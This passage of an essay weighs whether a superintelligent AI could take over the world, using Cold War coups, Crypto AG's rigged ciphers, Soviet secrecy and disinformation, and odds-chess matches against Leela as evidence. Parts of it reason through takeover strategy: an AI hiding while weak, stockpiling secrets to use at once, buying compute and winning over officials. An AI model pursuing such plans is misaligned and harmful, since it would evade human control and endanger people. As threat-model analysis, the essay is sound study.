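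American and British officers recruited Albanian exiles from refugee camps and sent them into Albania by boat, on foot and by parachute to find supporters and build a resistance movement. In January 1951 Hoxha's forces killed 29 men from one group of 43 and arrested the rest. The Americans sent in 49 agents in the twelve months from November 1950, and by the end of 1951 their base could reach only two survivors.

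The planners did not know that Kim Philby, the British official who helped to coordinate the landings from Washington, was a Soviet agent passing on the details. He lost his post in July 1951, but the operation continued because a team that landed in 1952 reported by radio that it was winning recruits. It asked for more men, weapons and money, and the CIA sent them. American analysts did not discover until December 1953 that Hoxha's police had captured the team and were controlling its messages.

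Smaller errors show how little the planners knew about the country. They printed leaflets for a population that was 80% illiterate. Their first radio broadcast went out at four in the afternoon, but the Albanian authorities did not switch on the electricity until six. Some of the exile leaders had worked for the Italian or German occupiers during the war, which helped Hoxha discredit them. A careful planner could have avoided most of these mistakes by asking a recent refugee a few questions.

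Philby and the false radio messages were harder to detect from a desk, but the number of agents lost was a strong clue that something was wrong. A better analyst might have acted on it a year or two earlier, which would have saved lives but might not have produced a revolt. O'Rourke doubts that the operation could have succeeded even without Philby, because exiles could not defeat Hoxha's security forces without open military support, and the operation was meant to keep the American role secret.

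### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's southern coast. They were supposed to hold a beachhead, encourage Cubans to rise against Fidel Castro, and make room for a new government. Castro's forces defeated them in less than three days, killing more than 100 and capturing nearly 1,200.

The planners had little reason to expect an uprising. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, concluded later that year that the agency had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders. The researcher Lloyd Free had surveyed urban Cubans in 1960 and found strong support for Castro, but his findings did not influence the plan. As the landings began, Castro's police rounded up tens of thousands of suspected opponents, including many who might have helped.

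President Kennedy changed the plan to make the American role less obvious. The CIA had first chosen to land the exiles near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where they could hide if the landing failed. Kennedy thought this would look too much like an invasion, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which was about 80 miles from those mountains and surrounded by swamp. Several of Kennedy's advisers still believed that the men could escape and become guerrillas. Kennedy also cancelled a second air strike on Castro's airfields, and the surviving Cuban planes sank two of the invaders' supply ships on the first day.

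Officials also misunderstood each other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy that the original plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about 30%, but Kennedy's circle took it as encouragement. Some CIA officers assumed that Kennedy would send in American forces if the landing was about to fail, although he had repeatedly said he would not. Checking a map, asking directly about the odds and reading Free's survey would have exposed much of the problem before anyone sailed. Better thinking could probably have prevented this disaster by stopping the invasion, but it is much less clear that it could have overthrown Castro, whom the CIA also failed to assassinate.

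### Where covert action worked, and how long it lasted

Governments friendly to the United States were the easiest to replace. O'Rourke finds that covert campaigns succeeded 70% of the time against American allies, 43% against countries in neither bloc, and only 10% against Soviet allies. Agents could move freely in an allied country, and many of these countries were small. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the average American military budget was more than 3,000 times the target's.

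A takeover would have required success against powerful rivals such as the Soviet Union. O'Rourke lists 23 covert campaigns meant to weaken it or break up its alliances. All 18 that began before 1979 failed. The three that succeeded, in Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Poland, came at the end of the Cold War, when Soviet power was already declining. Each relied on large numbers of local people. The Polish trade union Solidarity, for example, had more than nine million members before it received any covert American aid. The United States also spent over $6.6 billion supporting the Afghan rebels in the 1980s.

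One reason for the failures was that resistance networks were hard to keep secret. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked against the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, estimated that an anti-Soviet cell of ten people had a 50% chance of containing an informer. If each recruit is equally likely to be an informer, a network of 50 people has a 97% chance of containing one (1 − 0.5⁵). A resistance movement big enough to threaten a police state was therefore almost certainly too big to hide. A coup needs far fewer people, but they must already hold positions in the army or the government.

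Success often did not last. According to O'Rourke, about half of the governments that came to power this way later fell to a coup, revolution, war or assassination. New leaders faced the same voters, generals and neighbours as the old ones. Opponents called them puppets if they did what the United States wanted, but the United States gained little if they refused. After the coup in Iran, the shah stayed in power for 25 years, a long time by these standards, but the revolution of 1979 replaced him with a government bitterly hostile to the United States. In South Vietnam, generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 with American encouragement, but their rule was so unstable that it drew the United States deeper into the war.

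O'Rourke also compares what happened in different countries over ten years.

| Event within ten years | No covert attempt | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the government | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

Part of the difference must come from the choice of targets, since the United States was more likely to intervene in countries that were already unstable or hostile. O'Rourke tried to correct for this by comparing each target with similar countries that the United States had left alone. After this correction, failed attempts were still associated with more of all three events, but successful ones had no clear effect on any of them. So success did not reliably improve relations and failure probably worsened them, which is a serious problem for anyone who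 plans to keep trying until an attempt works.

### A plan that needs many countries

Suppose a takeover plan must replace the governments of all nine countries that now have nuclear weapons. If each attempt has a 39% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all nine succeed is 0.39⁹, or about 1 in 4,800. If only half of the new governments last, the chance of lasting success in each country falls to 19.5%. The table also shows the rate against Soviet allies, which were more like nuclear powers than Guatemala was.

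| Chance per country | Two countries | Five countries | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (average covert attempt) | 1 in 7 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 19.5% (average attempt, and the result lasts) | 1 in 26 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 10.3% (attempt against a Soviet ally) | 1 in 94 | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 770 million |

An actor would need to succeed about 93% of the time in each of the nine to have an even chance of winning them all (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52). No Cold War method came close to that success rate, even against weak countries.

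But the attempts may not be independent, which can make winning all nine countries much more likely. An actor might have a new technique for persuading officials, with a 40% chance that it is sound and works 90% of the time in every country, and a 60% chance that it is flawed and works only 5% of the time. The average chance per country is still 39%, but the chance of winning all nine is now about 0.4 × 0.9⁹, or 15%, more than 700 times higher than if the attempts were independent. An early victory can also make later ones easier, because a captured government brings money, soldiers and spies.

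Other links between countries work against the attacker. One well-placed informer can ruin several operations, as Philby did with landing after landing in Albania. A successful overthrow can also alert the next target. Che Guevara was in Guatemala in 1954 when President Jacobo Arbenz fell after his army refused to fight for him. Guevara and Castro concluded that a revolutionary government must replace the old army with one it can trust. The CIA, meanwhile, took Guatemala as a sign that the method worked, and the exiles it sent to the Bay of Pigs met Castro's new army.

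An attacker can also try more than once. Three independent attempts at 39% each would give a 77% chance of at least one success in a country, and about a 10% chance of succeeding in all nine. These estimates are optimistic, because the target learns from every failed attempt and the attacker has to keep control of the first governments it overthrows until the last one falls.

The Cold War evidence does not fit the example of a single decisive technique well. The same agency, using many of the same people and methods, succeeded in overthrowing the government in Iran and failed in Albania within the same few years. The biggest difference was in local conditions. Iran had officers and politicians ready to act, while in Albania the police controlled nearly everything. If local conditions mattered that much, a plan to take over the world would probably stall in the best-defended countries, however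 well it did elsewhere. To avoid this, an actor would need a method that works even where no powerful local group wants it to succeed, and neither superpower found one.

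## Espionage, codebreaking and deception

Even the best-defended countries, which could stop a coup, could not always keep their secrets. Some of the cleverest operations of the Cold War aimed to learn what a rival knew or to deceive people. Several worked far better than the coups did, and they are the strongest Cold War evidence of what cleverness can achieve.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, draws on internal histories from both agencies. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The Swiss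 parliament's intelligence oversight committee, GPDel, later examined the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), it accepted the history as authentic but found mistakes in what it said about Switzerland.

The operation began with a friendship between Boris Hagelin, who founded the company, and the American codebreaker William Friedman, whom he had known since the 1930s. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model designed entirely by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. Three years later the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names.

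A machine of this kind produces a long stream of digits that looks random, and adds it to the message. The receiver's machine produces the same stream and subtracts it. If P is the message and K the stream, an eavesdropper sees only C = P + K. But the NSA's streams secretly repeated themselves. When two stretches of text share the same K, the eavesdropper can subtract one from the other:

C₁ − C₂ = (P₁ + K) − (P₂ + K) = P₁ − P₂

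With the key gone, a skilled codebreaker can often separate the two remaining messages. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the rigging sometimes cut months of work to seconds. Friendly governments received a secure version.

At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American analysts could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. The table lists the main events in which the decrypts were useful, according to the Daily Herald.

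| Year | Event | What the decrypts provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Camp David peace talks | President Anwar Sadat's messages home to Egypt |
| 1979–81 | Hostage crisis in Iran | Iranian leaders' reactions to American proposals |
| 1980–88 | Iran–Iraq war | More than 19,000 Iranian messages |
| 1982 | Falklands War | Argentine military information, passed to Britain |
| 1986 | Bombing of a Berlin disco | Libyan messages about the attack |
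| 1989 | Hunt for Manuel Noriega of Panama | His hiding place in the Vatican's embassy |

The Libyan case is doubtful. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), an article on a European codebreaking alliance, reports that Dutch codebreakers never saw any Libyan traffic from Crypto machines and suspected that the attackers had used a different cipher.

The secret nearly came out several times. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unreadable. Managers noticed only after 50 machines had left the production line, and they sold those to banks. To keep the engineers quiet, the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, to design weaknesses that would look like honest mistakes if anyone found them. When Argentina suspected its machines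 in 1982, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and convinced the government that its main model was unbreakable.

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. Swiss television and the Baltimore Sun then made parts of the story public, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran started buying again almost at once. The BND sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018. Journalists did not publish the full story of who owned Crypto until 2020, fifty years after the purchase.

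Quite a few outsiders knew part of it. According to Jacobs, the BND gave details of the rigged ciphers to Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, apparently without revealing who owned the company. The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned about the owners in 1993, but according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), its successive heads told no more than two other employees and did not tell their defence ministers. They all had a reason to keep quiet, because they were reading the messages too.

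### The atomic spies

Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project is the clearest case of stolen knowledge speeding up the development of a weapon. Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) compares what they could have learned. David Greenglass was a machinist and Oscar Seborer a technician who worked on firing circuits, and security rules limited both to what their jobs required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, was much more dangerous. He attended meetings across the laboratory, understood how the plutonium bomb worked, and had helped design a plant for separating uranium. The fourth spy, Ted Hall, was a young physicist with less access than Fuchs.

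Estimates of the time saved are fairly close. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes the historian David Holloway's looser estimate of months or even years. If Fuchs saved six months to two years, the first Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without him, instead of in August 1949. That would have fit the CIA's 1946 forecast of 1950 to 1953, which became less accurate after three more years of analysis.

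The spies could not make the Soviet government believe them. John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviet Union, got the MAUD report to Moscow by October 1941. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet authorities did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. The Independent quotes his warning to an intelligence adviser: "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Stalin approved a small project a year later. He ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima, when it was public knowledge that a bomb could work.

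Soviet physicists could also do much of the work themselves. Before the German invasion in 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The stolen papers helped the scientists avoid approaches that would have failed, but left them many questions to answer. Khariton was still grateful, and suggested after the Cold War that Fuchs deserved a medal.

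The greatest shortage was uranium. In 1951, about half of the more than 600,000 people in the Soviet programme were mining uranium or looking for it. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the project, estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. One lucky find may therefore have helped nearly as much as the best spy, though it may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year.

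Codebreaking eventually exposed Fuchs. In 1949 American analysts identified him from decrypted Soviet cables, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He confessed to an interrogator from MI5, the British security service, early the next year. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* records that he received fourteen years in prison, the maximum sentence.

### The story that America made AIDS

In July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which the KGB used to plant stories, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist". It claimed that the American military had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland, and that the disease might soon reach India. The claim was false, since the virus had passed to humans from apes in Africa. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the letter had little effect, and two years passed before the next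 attempt.

That attempt was much better organised. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* publishes a telegram of September 1985 in which the KGB told Bulgarian state security about the campaign and asked for its help. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, also joined in. Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, gave the story a scientific appearance by writing a study with his wife Lilli which argued that Fort Detrick had built the virus. The study was handed out as a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and the Stasi later claimed a part in distributing it. Segal always said he had begun the research on his own initiative. The Stasi destroyed about 90% of its foreign intelligence files, so nobody can now establish how far it guided him.

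Within weeks, the press in Africa and India was repeating the claim. In 1987 the American presenter Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the CBS Evening News without asking the American government to respond. The historian Thomas Boghardt found that the story appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages that year alone.

The KGB's AIDS campaign built on suspicion that already existed. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), the historian Douglas Selvage explains that some gay Americans were already accusing their government of creating AIDS in 1983. Many Black Americans had good reason to distrust official medicine, because government doctors had watched Black men in Alabama suffer from untreated syphilis for forty years. Many Africans heard the correct explanation, that the virus came from Africa,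 as an attempt to blame them. The KGB mainly added the name of the laboratory. The campaign's success is therefore hard to measure, because people who believed the story in 1987 might have believed something similar without it.

Believing the story did serious harm. Studies in the United States and South Africa have linked such beliefs to riskier sex, less testing and less use of effective drugs. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, took AIDS conspiracy theories seriously, including the one about Fort Detrick, and his government delayed effective treatment. The MIT Press Reader gives an estimate of up to 300,000 additional deaths, though the KGB's story was only one of the causes.

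The Soviet Union gained very little by comparison. It had wanted to increase hostility to the United States and stir up political quarrels there. It probably did so to some extent, but it is hard to name an ally or a military base that the Americans lost as a result. An American government group publicised the deception, which embarrassed the Soviet Union and put pressure on it to limit such campaigns. Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992, but by then the story was spreading on its own and nobody could control or retract it.

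### The secret that tens of thousands kept

While the KGB was accusing the United States of making biological weapons, the Soviet Union was running a secret programme of its own. In 1972 it had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but starting in 1973 it had greatly expanded its work on them, much of it hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the programme at its height.

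Western governments had suspicions, especially after a deadly disease outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. But they did not understand the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account. That same year, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

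People often argue that large conspiracies must leak quickly because somebody always talks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated from three exposed scandals that each person who knows a secret has at least about a four in a million chance of revealing it in a given year. At that rate, 60,000 people would have about a 2% chance of keeping a secret for the sixteen years from 1973 to 1989 ((1 − 0.000004)^960,000). Half as many people would have about a 15% chance.

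The Soviet programme was either lucky or faced better odds than these. Many of its 60,000 workers knew only their own task, so far fewer could have revealed the whole programme. They also lived in a country with closed borders and no free press, where talking to a foreigner could mean prison. A state can impose these conditions, but an actor with intelligence alone would have to keep its helpers' work secret in places where they could telephone a journalist.

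The Soviet Union concealed the programme very successfully but gained little power from it. A government cannot deter its enemies with a weapon they do not know about, and the Soviet leaders never used the programme against the United States.

### Why knowing secrets did not give control

During the Iran hostage crisis, President Jimmy Carter often telephoned Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, to ask how Iran's leaders had reacted to the latest message. Inman said he could answer about 85% of the time. Few governments have had a better view of an opponent in a negotiation, yet Carter still had no safe way to make Iran release the hostages. A military rescue attempt failed in the desert, and Iran held the 52 Americans for 444 days.

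Sometimes the Americans may have lacked the will to act. The military governments of Argentina, Chile and their neighbours used Crypto machines to coordinate the killing of their opponents in the 1970s. Records gathered by the National Security Archive and the Washington Post show that the CIA was in a position to know much of this, but give little sign that the US government used the knowledge to stop the killings.

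The most important rivals were also the hardest to fool. The Soviet Union and China never bought a Crypto machine because they correctly suspected that the company had links to the West. American analysts could learn about them only from what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Covert overthrow also worked best against countries that posed little threat.

An opponent who discovers a leak can often close it. During the Falklands War, Argentina realised that Britain was reading its messages. It had no time to replace its cipher machines, so it began changing the keys every hour instead of every three days. Jacobs notes that an hour's traffic under one key might be too little for codebreakers to break.

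Argentina may have learned of the leak from a member of the British parliament, who said publicly in April 1982 that Britain had been reading Argentina's diplomatic messages. President Ronald Reagan took a similar risk in 1986 when he justified bombing Libya by describing on television what its embassy in East Berlin had reported before and after the disco attack. Iran noticed because it believed Libya used the same machines as it did, and it arrested Buehler six years later.

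A government that reads a rival's messages therefore has to weigh the benefit of acting on each one against the future information it could lose. Suppose a source provides information worth 10 units a year and should last another 20 years, for a total of 200 units. If acting on one message carries a 10% chance of exposing the source, the expected loss is 20 units, so the government should act only if it gains more than that. A more valuable source raises this threshold, so the government has to hold back more often.

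### When a secret can be decisive

These limits matter least when two sides are closely matched and one of them is ready to fight. In 1982 Britain had a fleet on its way to the Falklands but could not read messages from Crypto machines. According to Jacobs, a Dutch specialist travelled to Britain and explained how Argentina's machines worked, and British codebreakers then broke the messages. The CIA's history calls the ability to read Argentine messages critical to Britain's victory, and the BND's suggests that it may even have decided the war. Both agencies were praising their own operation, and Jacobs finds that they claimed too much credit elsewhere. But the suggestion is plausible, because Argentine aircraft sank several British ships and Britain could have lost.

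The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is a stronger example. American codebreakers learned where the Japanese navy planned to attack, and three American aircraft carriers were waiting. Their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost one. The Americans still needed the carriers to win, but without the codebreakers the carriers would probably have been in the wrong place.

A simple model shows why the balance of forces matters so much. Suppose the result of a war depends on the difference in strength plus luck, which follows a bell curve, and that a secret raises one side's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. The same secret would raise a 2% chance to only about 6%.

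The superpowers were closely matched in many ways, but nuclear deterrence meant that a small advantage was not enough for either to prevail. One side would have had to locate almost every enemy missile and submarine, and no spy or codebreaker came close to doing that.

An actor planning a takeover would also have less reason to protect its sources than Carter or Reagan did. It could collect secrets quietly for years and then use them all at once, and exposing its sources wouldn't matter if that one move succeeded. A mind without an army might be good at collecting secrets, since AI models were already finding new weaknesses in ciphers in 2026. But it would still need people or machines to act on what it knew.

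## Chess experiments on skill against material

The Cold War cannot show how much intelligence is worth apart from resources, because both superpowers had plenty of each and nobody could rerun the contest without one side's missiles. Chess players can run a similar experiment by removing pieces from the stronger player's side, repeating the game as often as they like, and counting the results.

### Pieces, ratings and engines

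Each player starts with sixteen pieces and tries to trap the other's king. Players give the pieces rough values: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for the queen. Each side starts with 39 points, leaving out the king. In a game with piece odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. At queen odds, the stronger player starts without the queen and has 30 points against the weaker player's 39.

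Elo ratings measure skill by results. If a player's opponent is rated d points higher, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player's expected score against an opponent 400 points stronger is 1/11, or about 9%. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a beginner might be rated around 1000 and a strong club player 1800, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by examining many possible continuations and judging the resulting positions. The best engines are rated above 3600.

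### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, whose general case against an AI takeover appeared earlier, tested how large a handicap an ordinary player needs against such an engine. Titotal had a rating of about 1100 and played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. With all the pieces on the board, the formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. The table shows what happened when Stockfish started with fewer pieces, as reported by titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*

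| Removed from Stockfish's side | Points removed | Amateur's extra material | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 8% | Lost every game |
| Rook | 5 | 15% | First win after about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 18% | Two wins, two losses |
| Queen | 9 | 30% | Nine wins in ten games |

Titotal tried to avoid large mistakes and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose their knights and bishops in a game at queen odds, the amateur's relative lead grows, from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was much less useful than its point value suggests, because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

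The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said there was no point in discussing the details because you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. Titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similar advantage, and a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent hostile one. Titotal accepted that the games could not show what advantage in such a conflict would be equivalent to an extra queen.

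Titotal also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks the value of a handicap depends on who receives it. He puts an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points for a player of about international master strength (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 for a player rated 1800, and about 50 for an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces so often that starting with one more makes little difference. So the comparison with an AI depends partly on how well people can use their armies and power stations against a kind of opponent they have never faced.

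### Engines that expect mistakes

The main objection to the experiment is that Stockfish looks for the moves that would work best against a perfect opponent, rather than against its actual one. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so little in its search favors positions that would confuse an amateur. A strong human giving odds would avoid exchanges and set traps. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the stronger player often has to sacrifice even more material to get chances to win.

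Joshi (2025) measured how much this matters at queen odds in *Search-contempt*. An engine explores a tree of its own moves and the opponent's replies. As an ordinary search continues, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so it finds the answer to each trap and discards the trap. Joshi's version searches the opponent's options briefly, then fixes how often each one is played in the search. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making a hasty player's mistakes while the engine continues to improve its own moves. The table gives the percentage of games each version won against the same opponent.

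| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more thought eventually made the results worse. Titotal had also tried giving Stockfish more time and still won easily.

Joshi modified Leela Chess Zero, an engine that volunteers develop. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how the team first used a setting called "contempt", which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent, and then trained much stronger neural networks for particular handicaps. An ordinary engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds, with games lasting roughly half an hour or more. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specially trained network won fourteen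 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same handicap and speed.

The best players in the world did no better in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 to Leela at knight odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at the same handicap and later lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook instead. People could still compete with Leela when they had much more time to think. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match at knight odds with two wins, one loss and five draws.

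### Jerusalem, November 2025

On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play Leela, mostly at rook odds. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws so that players would take the games seriously, and made sure nobody could get help from another engine. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of the 31 games at rook odds. The last row is the total minus the titled players' games.

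| Opponents | Games | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (average rating 2166) | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% |
| Titled players (2150 and above) | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 68% |
| Other players | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 75% |

Leela's score corresponds to a rating of 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players. Stronger opponents did slightly better, but by less than their ratings predicted. One reason is that Leela often allows an early draw when its opening has gone badly. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on and sometimes lost.

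The winners had to play almost perfectly. In each of the five human wins, the player scored at least 97% on the chess site's accuracy measure, while some players lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the positions so complicated that most players eventually overlooked something. The sample is small, and many of the players were young and improving, so their official ratings probably understated their strength. The organisers estimate that a slow game against Leela is fair for a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

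Leela performed much better when there was less time to think. In blitz games at rook odds, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

In early 2026 the team tried a larger handicap, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. The team offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz series. After about 300 games, Leela was scoring over 86%, so the team gave the players an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead. He won 20–14 after a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and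 the team expects Leela's results to worsen noticeably with every minute added to the clock.

These results undermine titotal's figures but not the claim that some handicap is always large enough. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the engine's strength at queen odds between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit, and estimated that each further point of material lowers its rating by about 70. Titotal's rating for slower games on the same site was 1600. A player rated 400 points below the engine would need about six more points of material (400/70 ≈ 5.7) for an even game, or roughly fifteen including the queen. Against Stockfish, titotal had broken even with six points. So an engine that took account of its opponent's weaknesses could give away more than twice as much material. Later versions of Leela are stronger.

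The true figure may be somewhat lower. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the online records overstate the engine's strength, because players who start winning move on to harder handicaps, while those who are losing keep trying. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace even when they have time to think.

### Where skill runs out

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that small changes in the starting position can make a player of any skill lose. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines a mind a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem. If it plays chess with only a king and pawns, even a casual player will beat it. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, where players gather resources and build armies at the same time, Hoel thinks starting 30 seconds late would probably be enough for it to lose consistently to the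 best humans. He also describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying, and compares it to starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map already covered by the enemy's bases. No strategy wins such a game reliably, so greater intelligence would not help.

The chess example is surely right, since a king and eight pawns are worth 8 points against a full army's 39. But that handicap is huge, and engines did far better with smaller ones than most people expected. Strong players used to be sure that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. Hoel's StarCraft example is a guess about a game nobody played, and the history of odds chess is a good reason to distrust such guesses.

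Hoel also says that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because prediction gets harder and numbers and position matter more. But in odds chess, complexity usually helps the stronger player. A novice who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess gave up after several losses to Leela at queen odds, but beat it within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights. That handicap is only three points larger, but it left Leela with so few pieces that the novice could eventually check every reply. Complexity favours the better thinker when careful thought can work through it, but not when it comes from unpredictable noise.

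Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, and Ben Edelman think the real world has a great deal of such noise. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they argue that this chaos limits how much extra intelligence can improve long-range strategy. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of large companies averaged lower than doctors, though the company heads earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence because it compares people within a narrow range of ability. One of Hoel's readers gave a better reply to the argument from chaos, saying that a plan does not require a forecast if it works under any conditions.

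Chess is most relevant to premise 5 of the Cold War argument, which infers from the superpowers' failure that an actor with fewer resources would probably fail too. Two equally good grandmasters with full sets of pieces may draw game after game, yet Leela can beat either of them at blitz even when it starts without a knight. A long deadlock between equals is therefore poor evidence about what a much stronger player could do with fewer resources.

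### Where the real world differs

In chess, both players see the whole board and know that a game has begun. One of titotal's readers pointed out that a hostile AI would have no reason to reveal itself while it was weak. But its opponents could hide things too, as Hoxha's police did when they used a captured team's radio to keep the CIA sending men to Albania.

The rules of chess also fix the moves. In a real conflict, an AI might invent a new weapon, although building it could take factories as well as an idea, as the atomic bomb did. People could also do things that a chess player cannot, such as cutting the other player's power. Titotal adds that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its servers at 800 kilometres an hour.

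Chess pieces never change sides, but a persuasive AI might win over some of its opponent's officials or soldiers, and governments that normally oppose each other might unite against an AI that people recognised as a threat. Chess players also cannot delay the game until they are stronger, and they can replace a captured piece only by moving a pawn across the whole board. An AI could spend years earning money and acquiring computers before anyone resisted it, although its opponents start with far more resources, which would also grow during those years.

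Some of those resources would be other AI systems. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and people assisted by AI tools. Odds chess forbids engine help, but a player with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. However, people would have to be able to trust their AI advisers, as chess players can trust Stockfish.

In chess, a fast thinker also has to wait for its opponent's move. Outside chess it could keep acting, and people might face time pressure closer to that of blitz, where the same engine was almost 600 points stronger. Laboratory work and construction would slow it down, but it would not have to wait for its opponents to act.

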